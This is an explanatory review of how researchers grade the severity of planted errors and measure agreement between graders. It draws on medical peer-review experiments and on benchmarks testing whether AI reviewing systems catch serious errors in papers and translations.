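All three doctors chose the same category for only 23 of the errors (20%), all in category C, which means no harm. At least two agreed on 85 errors (72%). The doctors gave one potassium overdose of 43% three different grades, C, D and F, ranging from no harm to a longer hospital stay. Hermanspann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the difficulty of judging harm that didn't happen and partly to differences between the doctors' hospitals. Grading planted errors also involves judging harm that didn't happen, so one independent grader is probably too few.

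Hiding the outcome from the doctors mattered because people tend to judge a decision more harshly if they know it turned out badly, which psychologists call outcome bias. In a planted-error study, a grader who sees that a whole solution is wrong may give a high severity grade to a harmless slip in it. A grader who learns that nine out of ten raters missed an error may decide from that number, rather than from the error's effects, that it was trivial or dangerously well hidden.

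### Asking a model for an error of a given grade

Researchers can also ask a language model for an error of a given severity, such as a major one, and record the requested grade as the actual grade. This scales easily, but the model may not produce the error requested. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), GPT-4 inserted errors of specified types into reports on medical scans, and two radiology doctors checked 198 of them. They confirmed 95% of the errors meant to confuse left and right, but only 63% of those meant to change negation, such as a missing "no".

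The researchers asked for types of error and didn't test levels of severity. A severity level is probably harder to produce on request, because "major" is vaguer than "swap left and right" and depends on the rest of the text. The study also used an old GPT-4 model, and current models would presumably do better.

Even a model that follows the instructions may not produce comparable grades. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors of four types, accepting an edit only if it passed an automatic check and retrying if it didn't. They warn that their levels, from subtle to blatant, are comparable only within a type. A "subtle" citation error may be easier or harder to find than a "subtle" mathematical one, so pooling all the "subtle" errors could mix different levels of difficulty.

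### Using the repair test

Grades can also come from the repair test, and a version of it can be automated. *MQM-APE* (2024) has a language model mark and correct errors in a translation, and keeps only the errors whose correction improves the translation. Comparing the whole text before and after the repair limits the effect of a model that marks too many errors. But any mistake the model makes in that comparison directly affects the grades.

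The repair test's bias comes from the choice of outcome, because the test treats effects on anything else as harmless, as with Ghafouri's wrong medicine orders. It also can't rank errors that all change the outcome. A researcher can therefore use it to separate answer-changing errors from the rest, then ask independent graders how bad each change would be.

### Setting the grades before the test

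Graders should finish before any rater sees the texts, because changing a few borderline grades afterwards can change the result. Suppose a study plants ten major and ten minor errors, and raters catch six of each, a catch rate of 60% for both grades. The researcher then regrades four borderline errors, moving two missed errors from major to minor and two caught errors from minor to major. Raters have now caught eight of ten major errors and four of ten minor ones. Each change is defensible, but together they create a gap of 40 percentage points between the two catch rates.

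This can happen without dishonesty. Someone who expects raters to catch major errors will naturally check whether a missed one was really major, but won't recheck the ones they caught.

The researcher also needs to decide in advance what to do when graders disagree. Hermanspann and colleagues left the 33 errors on which no two doctors agreed out of their severity totals and discussed them separately. In a planted-error study, leaving out disputed errors after seeing the results could change the catch rates, even unintentionally. Weights also need to be set in advance. A researcher who wants to try several, as Freitag and colleagues did, can use a pilot set of errors and keep the main set for the test.

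Raters sometimes show in their comments that a grade is wrong, for example by pointing out that a "local" error also affects a later calculation. The researcher should correct the grade, but report results under both the original and corrected grades, and check the errors that nobody commented on just as carefully.

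## How far graders agree on severity

Two graders using the same severity scale will still grade some planted errors differently. If they disagree often, a catch rate for "major" errors depends partly on whose grades the researcher used. Different measures of agreement can rank the same two pairs of graders in opposite orders.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of errors that both graders gave the same grade. Suppose two graders in each of two studies sort 100 errors into minor and major.

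| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders chose minor | 60 | 85 |
| Both graders chose major | 20 | 5 |
| Only grader A chose major | 10 | 5 |
| Only grader B chose major | 10 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The second pair agreed more often but has the lower kappa. Kappa discounts the agreement that two people would reach if they assigned grades at random in their usual proportions:

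kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

In the first study, each grader called 70 errors minor and 30 major. Random grades in those proportions would match 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. In the second study, each grader called 90 errors minor and 10 major. Random grades would then match 82% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

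Two graders who call almost every error minor will agree most of the time even if they can't recognize a major one. In the first study, grader B agreed on 20 of the 30 errors that grader A called major. In the second, grader B agreed on only 5 of 10.

A low kappa doesn't always mean the graders were less accurate, because kappa also depends on the share of errors that are major. Suppose two graders each get one grade in ten wrong, independently of each other. They agree on 82% of errors whatever that share is, but their kappa is 0.64 if half the errors are major and 0.25 if one in twenty is. Researchers can prevent this confusion by publishing the count for each of the four combinations of grades as well as kappa.

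Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, even though a grader who chooses "minor" where a colleague chose "critical" disagrees more than one who chose "major". Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. Suppose two graders each call 40 errors minor, 40 major and 20 critical, and disagree on 20 of the 100. Raw agreement is 80% and ordinary kappa is 0.69 wherever the disagreements fall. If all 20 are between minor and major, weighted kappa is 0.75. If all 20 are between minor and critical, it is 0.50. These weighted figures count a two-level gap as twice as bad as a one-level gap. Some researchers square the distance instead, which gives 0.82 and 0.29, so a published weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the weights are reported.

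Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders, with missing grades, and with scores as well as categories. For the two studies above, it is almost the same as kappa. By convention, a value below 0.667 is too low for even tentative conclusions. Unlike a correlation, alpha falls when one grader is consistently harsher. If one grader's scores are always 10 points below a colleague's, their correlation is 1 but alpha is lower.

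### Whether, where and how bad

Graders can disagree about whether a text contains an error, where the error is, or how bad it is. A researcher who plants an error knows that it exists and where it is, but graders can still disagree on both points unless the researcher tells them what was changed.

People agree well on whether a text contains an error when they can compare it with the truth. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked answers from 17 language models against verified answers and evidence, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. Agreement falls as the categories become finer. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), which covers false statements in Arabic, experts labelled each answer and a second person checked the labels. Kappa was 0.92 for whether there was an error, 0.86 for its broad type and 0.80 for its exact type. These figures probably overstate agreement,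 because checking someone else's label is easier than assigning one from scratch.

Agreement is much worse when people have to search for errors themselves. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid crowd workers to mark errors in short hotel blurbs that a language model had written from longer descriptions. They ran three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing two test items, one of which described a Dubai hotel with views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed. When the team examined 60 of the marked passages, 32 contained no error, so if a second group had graded the severity of all 60, more than half of their grades would have been for errors that didn't exist. Of the other 28, the team judged that 13 would have a low impact on the business, 13 a medium impact (guests might complain) and two a high impact (guests would probably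 want compensation).

Telling graders what was changed removes most of this problem. The annotators for *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) saw each original text beside its altered version and identified the type of false statement planted in it. They reached an average kappa of 0.83. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more about code reviews when they had a written description of the bug. But people who know exactly what is wrong can still disagree about its severity, as the three doctors who graded the intravenous feeding orders did.

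### Translators marking the same texts

Translation research has the most evidence on severity grades. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in over 100,000 translated segments with the whole document in view. They also had professionals and crowd workers score translations on a seven-point scale. The crowd workers' scores correlated poorly with the scores calculated from the professionals' error marks, and some automatic metrics correlated better. Many earlier published comparisons of translation systems relied on crowd workers, so some of their conclusions may have been wrong.

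The professionals didn't agree especially well with each other either. According to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023), agreement between pairs of them was about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, where 1 is perfect agreement. People who gave each translation a single score agreed clearly less.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (October 2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared independent sets of human annotations of the same translations and reported agreement on major and minor errors separately. They measured agreement with F1, treating one person's marks as the correct answers and another's as attempts to find them. Two marks matched if they overlapped by at least one character and had the same severity. An F1 of 0.33 for minor errors means that if two translators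 each marked ten, about three would match.

| Translations | Same passage, any severity | Major errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 competition, 2 language pairs | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 2025 competition, 14 language pairs | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Apple's own set, 70 language pairs | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The translators disagreed mostly about whether there was an error and where it was. On the 2023 texts, about half the marks had no counterpart even when severity didn't have to match. Requiring the same severity lowers F1 from 0.51 to between 0.33 and 0.45. This suggests translators who marked the same passage gave it the same severity in roughly two thirds to nine tenths of cases. Graders who are told where a planted error is should therefore have a considerably higher F1 than 0.33 or 0.45.

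The translators agreed more about major errors than minor ones in both competition sets, although minor errors were more common and so more likely to match by accident. In Apple's own set, agreement was higher on minor errors. That set includes many language pairs with few available annotators, and agreement on the overall score was close to zero or negative for English to Hindi and English to Thai. Poor annotation may have hidden the difference seen in the competition sets, but the result shows that people don't always agree more about major errors.

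High agreement can also come from one obvious fault that carries a fixed penalty. For translations into Egyptian Arabic, the human alpha was above 0.90, far better than for most other languages, largely because about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic and annotators had to give a score of zero to any text in the wrong variant. The language models in the study had the same instructions but gave the translations high scores.

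For nearly all the other languages, alpha was below 0.667. Almaghout and colleagues caution that this threshold may be unrealistic for a task as subjective as marking translation errors. The four models they tested came close to human agreement on major errors but not on minor ones. On the 2023 texts, the models' F1 with human annotators was 0.31 to 0.43 for major errors and 0.12 to 0.17 for minor errors.

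### A Pali scholar and three models

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* compares severity grades from a person and from models on 500 translations from Pali. Máté Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, graded each translation as valid, minor error or major error. A panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same translations by majority vote. The errors occurred naturally, and the panel had to find them as well as grade them. The published totals are enough to work out the full set of counts.

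| Metzger's grade | Panel: valid | Panel: minor | Panel: major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (310) | 208 | 96 | 6 |
| Minor (99) | 4 | 69 | 26 |
| Major (91) | 1 | 5 | 85 |

The grades matched for 362 of the 500 translations (72.4%), with a kappa of 0.56. Of the 138 disagreements, 107 were about whether there was an error at all. Where both sides saw an error, they gave it the same severity in 154 of 185 cases (83%), with a kappa of 0.67. Agreement in a planted-error study should be closer to this higher level, because nobody disputes that the error exists.

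Nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring grades, so a weighted kappa that counts two-level gaps double is 0.66. When they disagreed, the panel was usually harsher than Metzger, calling 26 of his minor errors major but only five of his major errors minor. A study that used the panel's grades would therefore include milder errors in its "major" group and many translations that Metzger thought were fine in its "minor" group.

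Metzger chose the 500 translations to include many difficult cases, such as ones that two panels of models had scored differently, so agreement on an ordinary sample would probably be higher. The comparison also has only one human grader. Metzger says that the boundaries between valid and minor, and between minor and major, partly depend on judgement, especially in passages that are open to interpretation.

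### Ranking types of error

Graders who can't agree on the severity of each error might still agree on which types are worse. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* describes an experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues with planted errors in Chinese descriptions of photographs. Two native speakers wrote a correct description of each photograph and changed one character to make each error. The errors concerned a person's age, gender, type of clothing or clothing colour. Twenty-five university students scored the quality of each flawed description from 0 to 100, using either the photograph or the correct description as a guide. GPT-4o, Doubao, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored the same descriptions, though the two DeepSeek models saw only text.

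The students gave the lowest scores to gender errors, followed by colour, age and clothing type. Only Doubao, when working from text, produced the same ranking. The other three models rated age errors as slightly worse than colour errors.

The human ranking isn't stable either. When van Miltenburg and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2020, people judged colour errors the worst, followed by gender, clothing type and age. The later team suggests the difference may come from running the experiment in a laboratory instead of with crowd workers, and from not showing the correct description next to the photograph. Within the later experiment, the students scored colour and clothing errors about 6 points lower when they saw the photograph instead of the correct description.

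Nobody told the students that the descriptions contained errors. A student who overlooked the changed character would give a high score, so an error that was hard to see would look mild even if it was severe. A ranking from graders who knew about each error would be better evidence, for both people and models.

### Different grades for the same bug

Duplicate bug reports provide a natural test of agreement, because several users often report the same bug without knowing about each other's reports. In *On the Unreliability of Bug Severity Data*, Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015) examined duplicates from the open-source projects OpenOffice, Mozilla and Eclipse, and found that about 51% had inconsistent severity labels.

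Some of these labels are probably careless. Bug-report forms can have a default grade, and researchers have suspected that many people leave it unchanged. Other differences may be reasonable. Someone who lost a day's work to a rare bug will call it critical, while someone who noticed it in passing will call it minor. Tian and colleagues treat the result as a warning about bug severity data in general, but note that other researchers still need to check reports without duplicates.

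Software that assigns severity labels can't match every human label if people often give the same bug different ones. Using an assessment method that accounts for this disagreement, Tian and colleagues found that existing tools agreed with human labels 77 to 86% of the time.

Graders also disagree about the severity of security flaws, even though specialists often grade them using standard schemes. Croft, Babar and Li (2021) found in *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* that different databases rated severity inconsistently, and they describe the grading as difficult, subjective manual work.

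### How wrong grades change the catch rates

Suppose raters catch 80% of major errors and 40% of minor ones, and a study plants 50 of each. A grader gives the wrong label to a fifth of each group. The 50 errors labelled major then include 40 major errors and 10 minor ones, so raters catch 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72% of them. They catch 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48% of the errors labelled minor. Mislabelling alone has reduced the gap between the two catch rates from 40 percentage points to 24.

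With equal groups and the same share of wrong labels in each, the calculation is:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − 2 × share of wrong labels).

| Wrong labels | Catch rate, labelled major | Catch rate, labelled minor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 10% | 76% | 44% | 32 points |
| 20% | 72% | 48% | 24 points |
| 30% | 68% | 52% | 16 points |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

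Mislabelling shrinks the measured gap in catch rates more when major errors are rare. Suppose the study plants 20 major errors and 80 minor ones, and the grader again mislabels a fifth of each group. The grader then labels 32 errors major, but 16 of them are actually minor. Raters catch 60% of the errors labelled major and about 42% of those labelled minor, a gap of only 18 points.

Agreement between graders helps estimate how many labels are wrong. If errors fall into two equal groups and two graders independently mislabel a fifth of each, the graders agree 68% of the time and kappa is 0.36. Under these conditions, the observed gap between the groups is the true gap multiplied by the square root of kappa, here 0.6. A researcher who observed a gap of 24 points could estimate a true gap of 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. But if both graders make the same mistakes, such as underestimating omissions, kappa will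 be high and the correction will be too small.

Wrong grades can also create a gap in catch rates where none exists, if the grader's mistakes depend on how noticeable the errors are. Suppose raters catch 80% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones, whatever their severity. Half of the 50 major errors and half of the 50 minor errors are obvious, so the true catch rate is 60% for both grades. If a grader demotes ten subtle major errors to minor and promotes ten obvious minor errors to major, the catch rate becomes 68% for errors labelled major and 52% for those labelled minor. The raters then seem better at catching serious errors, but only because the grader was influenced by how easy the errors were to see.

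### Noise or a real difference

These calculations assume that each error has a correct grade, which graders sometimes fail to give. This is reasonable when a grader is tired or has misread the scale, but less so when two graders have different uses for the text in mind. A wrong opening time in a guidebook may be trivial to an editor checking its style but serious to a tour operator bringing a group.

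Having the same grader repeat the work can help separate the two explanations. Graders who change their own grades from one week to the next are adding noise, while graders who repeat their own grades but differ from each other probably have different standards. Consistency doesn't show that a standard is a good one. In *HALAS* (2026), GPT-4o mini graded false passages in automatic speech transcripts as minor, moderate or severe, five times each. Its agreement with itself was high (kappa above 0.79), but this doesn't show whether people would choose the same grades.

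Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to measure how much disagreement comes from the task itself. They used four labelling tasks from education, such as rating the grammar of sentences by language learners. Two graduate students labelled a sample from each task with the same instructions as the models. The researchers assumed that mistakes people also made came partly from ambiguity in the task, and attributed the rest to the model. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 reduced the error attributed to the model, while the error attributed to ambiguity changed by less than one percentage point in each task.

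Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that better models can't remove the ambiguity. They may well be right, but their formula makes a stable result likely. It calculates the ambiguous part as h × m ÷ (h + m), where h is the human error rate and m is the model's. If people are wrong 15% of the time and the model's error rate falls from 40% to 30%, the ambiguous part falls only from 10.9% to 10.0%, whatever the cause of the improvement. Testing the idea would require separate evidence of which items are ambiguous, such as experts defending different labels after discussion.

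If graders disagree because they have different readers in mind, averaging their grades can produce a grade that none of them gave. Suppose half the graders put an error at level 1 because they are thinking of a casual reader, and the other half put it at level 4 because they are thinking of a patient. The average of 2.5 doesn't reflect the error's severity for either reader. The researcher can either tell all the graders which use to assume or report separate results for each use.

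### Definitions, examples and adjudication

Clearer definitions sometimes improve agreement. A written rubric probably improved agreement about missing facts in Fox and colleagues' clinical notes, but a decision guide did not improve it for the medication-error index. Merging that index's categories is easy and raised agreement, but the merged scale can't show distinctions that the researcher may need.

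Examples may be more useful when graders disagree about neighbouring grades. Xu and colleagues recommend adding examples near the boundary in that case, and rewriting the definitions when people choose grades that are far apart. In their study, 200 additional labelled examples helped a model considerably on a task where most human mistakes were between neighbouring levels. No method helped much on a task where the human mistakes were mostly larger. The study covered only four tasks, so this is just a plausible rule of thumb. Almaghout and colleagues found that giving models examples of marked translations did not improve the models' agreement with people.

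Almaghout and colleagues cite experiments in which translators agreed more when they marked two translations of the same text together, or when they started from errors suggested by a model. In a planted-error study, however, graders who start from a model's suggestions may simply adopt its severity grades.

A majority vote should help if graders make independent mistakes. Three graders who are each wrong a fifth of the time would produce a wrong majority about 10% of the time, which would raise the observed gap in the earlier example from 24 points to about 32. The Pali study suggests that models' mistakes may not be independent enough for voting to help much. Its panel had a kappa of 0.56 with Metzger, while the three individual models had 0.53 to 0.57, so voting barely improved agreement.

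In adjudication, another person, usually an expert, settles disputed cases. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of false statements in medical text, the first annotators mostly agreed that there was no error, while the medical experts and fact checkers who reviewed their work mostly agreed that there was one. This was partly expected because the reviewers received only passages in which something had already suggested an error. But alpha was low within all three groups, including the experts, even though raw agreement was moderate to high. An expert's decision gives each error a single grade, but another expert might have chosen a different one.

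Researchers who adjudicate grades should therefore publish the agreement measured before adjudication, as *HalluTruthQA-4K* does. They can also calculate catch rates using only the errors on which the original graders agreed, if they decide to do so before seeing the results. In the example with a fifth of the labels wrong, two independent graders would agree on 68% of the errors, and only about 6% of those shared labels would be wrong. The observed gap would then be about 35 points instead of 24, but the calculation would leave out almost a third of the errors.

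## Whether raters catch serious errors more often than minor ones

Raters usually catch errors graded serious somewhat more often than those graded minor, but they miss a large share of both. The evidence goes back to the 1990s, when medical journal editors began planting errors in papers to test their reviewers. AI researchers now run similar tests on language models that review papers. The size and sometimes the direction of the gap depend on what the graders meant by "serious".

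### Reviewers at medical journals

In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn published an experiment they had run at the *British Medical Journal*. They took a paper the journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average, and about one in six mentioned none. The weaknesses were not graded by severity, so the result shows how much reviewers missed but not whether they caught serious weaknesses more often than minor ones.

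Baxt and colleagues did grade their errors in an experiment published the same year. They wrote a paper about an invented trial of propranolol, a heart drug, for migraine, and put 10 major and 13 minor errors into it. They sent the paper to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and received 203 reviews, 199 of which included a recommendation on what the journal should do with it.

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors caught | Minor errors caught |
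|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| All | 199 | 34% | 23% |

All three groups of reviewers caught a larger share of the major errors than of the minor ones. The average reviewer found 3.4 of the 10 major errors and 3.0 of the 13 minor ones. But 68% of the reviewers didn't realize that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions, which is one of the most serious errors a paper can have.

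The gap of 11 percentage points rests on only 23 errors, so it is imprecise even with 199 reviewers. Another researcher's ten major errors might have been easier or harder to spot. Suppose the catch rates of individual errors vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, whatever their grade. Two random groups of 10 and 13 errors would then typically differ by about 8 points (20 × √(1/10 + 1/13) = 8.4), so an 11-point gap could easily arise by chance. Recruiting more reviewers wouldn't help. To detect a true gap of that size reliably, a study would need about 50 errors of each grade, spread over several papers.

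Catch rates varied widely among major errors in the largest of these experiments. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed a trial that assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. Over several months, each reviewer received the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper.

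On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33%. They were best at noticing biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that makes the groups unequal from the start, which over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed out. They were worse at noticing errors about the study's context. The label "major" was therefore a poor guide to how likely reviewers were to report an error.

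Training made little difference. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in scientific publishing, says in its summary of the earlier report on the same trial that both trained groups found more major errors than the untrained group at first, but this advantage was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection.

In both experiments, the reviewers who recommended rejection had found more errors. Among those who didn't reject a BMJ paper, fewer than 40% noticed the biased randomisation. Finding errors may lead reviewers to reject a paper, but an unfavourable view of a paper can also lead them to find more errors. In 2010, Emerson and colleagues sent reviewers one of two versions of an invented paper, one reporting that a treatment worked and the other that it made no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported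 no difference. They also gave higher marks for methods to the version in which the treatment worked, although the two methods sections were identical.

Some of the gap between major and minor errors may come from what reviewers choose to report, though this was probably not the main reason for it. *The Peer Review Process* (Drozdz and Ladomery, 2024) describes the usual report as free text that lists several major and minor points. A reviewer who has found a fatal flaw may not bother to mention a wrong unit. If this were common, reviewers who recommended rejection should have reported few minor errors, but in Baxt's experiment they reported more of them than anyone else.

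### Three levels of error in 30 papers

Experiments on AI reviewers can use many more errors, because a model can read every version of every paper. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers and tested twelve reviewing systems, including their own, Skepthical. The table shows the share of errors caught, averaged over the systems that caught more than a few per cent (ten in astrophysics and nine in machine learning). The bottom row is the average of the four types.

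| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General issues | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |
| Average | 41% | 38% | 56% | 51% | 51% | 67% |

The systems caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones in every row, but on average they caught clear errors no more often than subtle ones. Each percentage for a single error type and level comes from only about 15 errors. Zubeldia and colleagues tested for a steady rise in detection across the three levels and found one for citations in both fields, but for numbers and mathematics only in machine learning.

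Performance on general issues fell sharply at the middle level in both fields. The subtle errors were cosmetic, such as "affect" for "effect" or a symbol changed from lower to upper case. The clear ones included a sentence that contradicted the paper's own methods and a mention of preliminary checks found nowhere else in the paper. Zubeldia and colleagues explain that typos are easier to spot than such inconsistencies. This is the closest the benchmark comes to comparing harmless errors with misleading ones, and the systems did better on the harmless ones. The comparison is imperfect, though, because some of the clear errors were also fairly harmless, such as a reference to the wrong figure.

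The levels for the other types depend mostly on how large or visible an error is, which can have little to do with its consequences, as four of the planted errors show.

| Planted error | Level | Effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|
| A sum in a formula starts at n = 0 instead of n = 1 | Subtle | The first term divides by zero, so nobody can use the formula as printed |
| A coefficient in a formula changes from 2 to 4 | Subtle | Anyone who reuses the formula gets wrong values |
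| "14" galaxies becomes "140" in the abstract | Blatant | Small, because the rest of the paper and a table still give 14 |
| A new sentence describes 40% of cases as impossible and the other 75% as acceptable | Blatant | The reader sees that the shares exceed 100% and distrusts both |

None of these edits changed the scientists' findings, because the calculations were finished before anyone altered the text. If the outcome is the paper's main result, a repair test would grade all four as local. Their effect also depends on the reader, since an error in the abstract has more effect on someone who reads nothing else, and a wrong formula has more effect on someone who builds on it. The rise in detection from subtle to blatant errors therefore mainly confirms that the blatant ones were easier to see, as intended, and is little evidence of whether AI reviewers pay more attention to errors that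 matter.

The catch rate depended more on the system and its instructions than on how blatant the error was. Systems caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones, by an average of 15 points in astrophysics and 16 in machine learning. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received the same one-sentence request for a referee report, their catch rates differed by 49 and 53 points in the two fields. Replacing that sentence with a long set of reviewing instructions raised the catch rate of the coding agent Claude Code by 32 and 39 points. The three strongest systems caught 57 to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weaker systems caught a far smaller share of the blatant ones.

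A panel of models decided which errors each review had caught. To check the panel, one of the researchers judged the reviews of a single paper without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel agreed in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel counted an error as caught and the researcher did not, so the rates in the table may be slightly too high.

### False alarms in the same benchmark

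Zubeldia and colleagues also report the share of each system's complaints about the unaltered papers that their checks judged false. This share differs from a false-alarm rate per error-free item, and the two can move in opposite directions. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 made 131 complaints about the 15 machine-learning papers, of which 12 were false (9%). With the long instructions, it made fewer false complaints (nine), but they were a larger share of its 69 complaints (13%).

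By this measure, all the systems except two small specialised models were below 9% in astrophysics, and most were below 10% in machine learning. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. Among the leading systems, 30% of their complaints about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues.

Short instructions that named the four types of error raised the models' catch rates on the astrophysics papers by 8 to 16 points compared with the one-sentence request. But 17 to 27% of their complaints about the unaltered papers were then false, up from 1 to 9%. Some of the extra catches may only reflect more frequent objections. Because a false alarm involves no planted error, it has no severity level, and a system's catch rates at all three levels have to be read against the same false-alarm rate.

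The false-alarm figures are also less certain than the catch rates. The models that judged complaints about general issues agreed with each other only moderately (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58), while the models that matched reviews to planted errors agreed closely (0.90 or more).

### Errors that share a paper

A rater who finds a glaring error may stop looking, or may become suspicious and read the rest more carefully. Radiologists call the first effect "satisfaction of search", meaning that after finding one abnormality in a scan, they are more likely to miss another. If this happens in planted-error studies, the catch rate for minor errors depends on which serious errors are in the same text. This could have affected Schroter's experiment, where a BMJ paper had 14 planted errors, and Baxt's, where the paper had 23.

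Zubeldia and colleagues randomly assigned the level of each error in an altered copy, so they could compare errors that shared a copy with mild errors to errors that shared a copy with glaring ones.

| Worst of the other three errors | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Subtle | 47% |
| Clear | 50% |
| Blatant | 45% |

The catch rate was 4.9 points lower when the worst neighbour was blatant than when it was clear, but the 95% interval ran from 11.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher. The data are therefore consistent with either no interference or a moderate amount. They provide almost no evidence about errors with only subtle neighbours, because such errors were rare. Each neighbour had a one in three chance of being subtle, so all three were subtle for about one error in 27, or roughly 13 of the 357.

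Zubeldia and colleagues also note that every altered copy had four errors, so the test can't show whether an error is easier or harder to find when it is the only one. Testing this would take twelve altered copies of each paper instead of three. Doing it for just five papers would have cost about as much as the whole astrophysics part of the benchmark.

The result may not carry over to people, who get tired and run short of time. Baxt's results are weak evidence against satisfaction of search, the tendency to stop looking after finding an error, because the reviewers who caught the most major errors also caught the most minor ones. But careful reviewers would catch more of both, which could hide that tendency. A cleaner test would plant the same minor error in two copies of a paper, add a fatal flaw to one of them, and randomly assign each reviewer a copy.

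### Errors that break the argument

Two studies of AI reviewers planted errors that change what a paper claims. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* put 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Two openly available models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, reviewed the papers, and an error counted as caught only if the review correctly identified its location and what was wrong. The models caught 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when they were also instructed to check claims against results, tables and figures.

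The study sorted its errors by kind and didn't grade their severity, but detection rates differed between kinds. Given only the text, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with p = 0.08, and Qwen2.5-VL caught 28%. For numbers in the abstract or introduction that conflicted with the results, Pixtral-Large caught 36% and Qwen2.5-VL caught 1%. Neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as a sentence claiming that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

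A reversed trend is the opposite of what the experiment found, so it is probably at least as serious an error as a misused p-value. But a reader can spot the misused p-value within one sentence, while finding the reversed trend requires comparing the sentence with a table. Both models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably catch more. Still, the pattern suggests the models' success depended more on where the evidence was than on how serious the error was.

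Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, asked whether an AI review changes at all when the reasoning in a paper is broken. They used a model to map each paper's argument: its main findings, the conclusions that support each finding, and the results that support each conclusion. The model then broke one of those links and edited the text to match. There were three kinds of edit:

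- **Finding:** a claim that a system beat certain earlier methods became a claim that it beat "all existing models".
- **Conclusion:** an invented extra gain of 7% joined a real gain of 5%.
- **Result:** a score of 0.907 in a table became 0.807, which no longer supported the conclusion.

From 133 papers, the researchers made 391 copies with broken reasoning and, for comparison, 540 with harmless changes. For the harmless changes, they switched sentences between active and passive voice, changed American to British spelling, added small grammar and spelling mistakes, or moved tables to the end. About a dozen AI reviewing systems then reviewed the originals and the copies.

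Dycke and Gurevych compared each system's review of an altered copy with its review of the original. They looked at the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. If a system detects broken reasoning, its reviews should become more critical after that change than after a spelling change. None of the systems showed a significant difference on any of the three measures.

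To check that their method could detect a difference, they also simulated a good reviewer, which paraphrased a real review of the original, added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the score. The method clearly detected the difference. Averaged over the three measures, the gap between broken and harmless copies was 1.70 standard deviations of the ordinary variation between reviews, compared with 0.13 for the best real system.

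The systems responded to errors that undermined a paper's claims about as much as they did to cosmetic ones. This comparison is stronger than most because both groups of edits were made to the same papers and changed similar amounts of text. However, although the human checkers judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, their agreement with each other on that question was low (0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance). For instance, some thought that adding the word "significant" was harmless.

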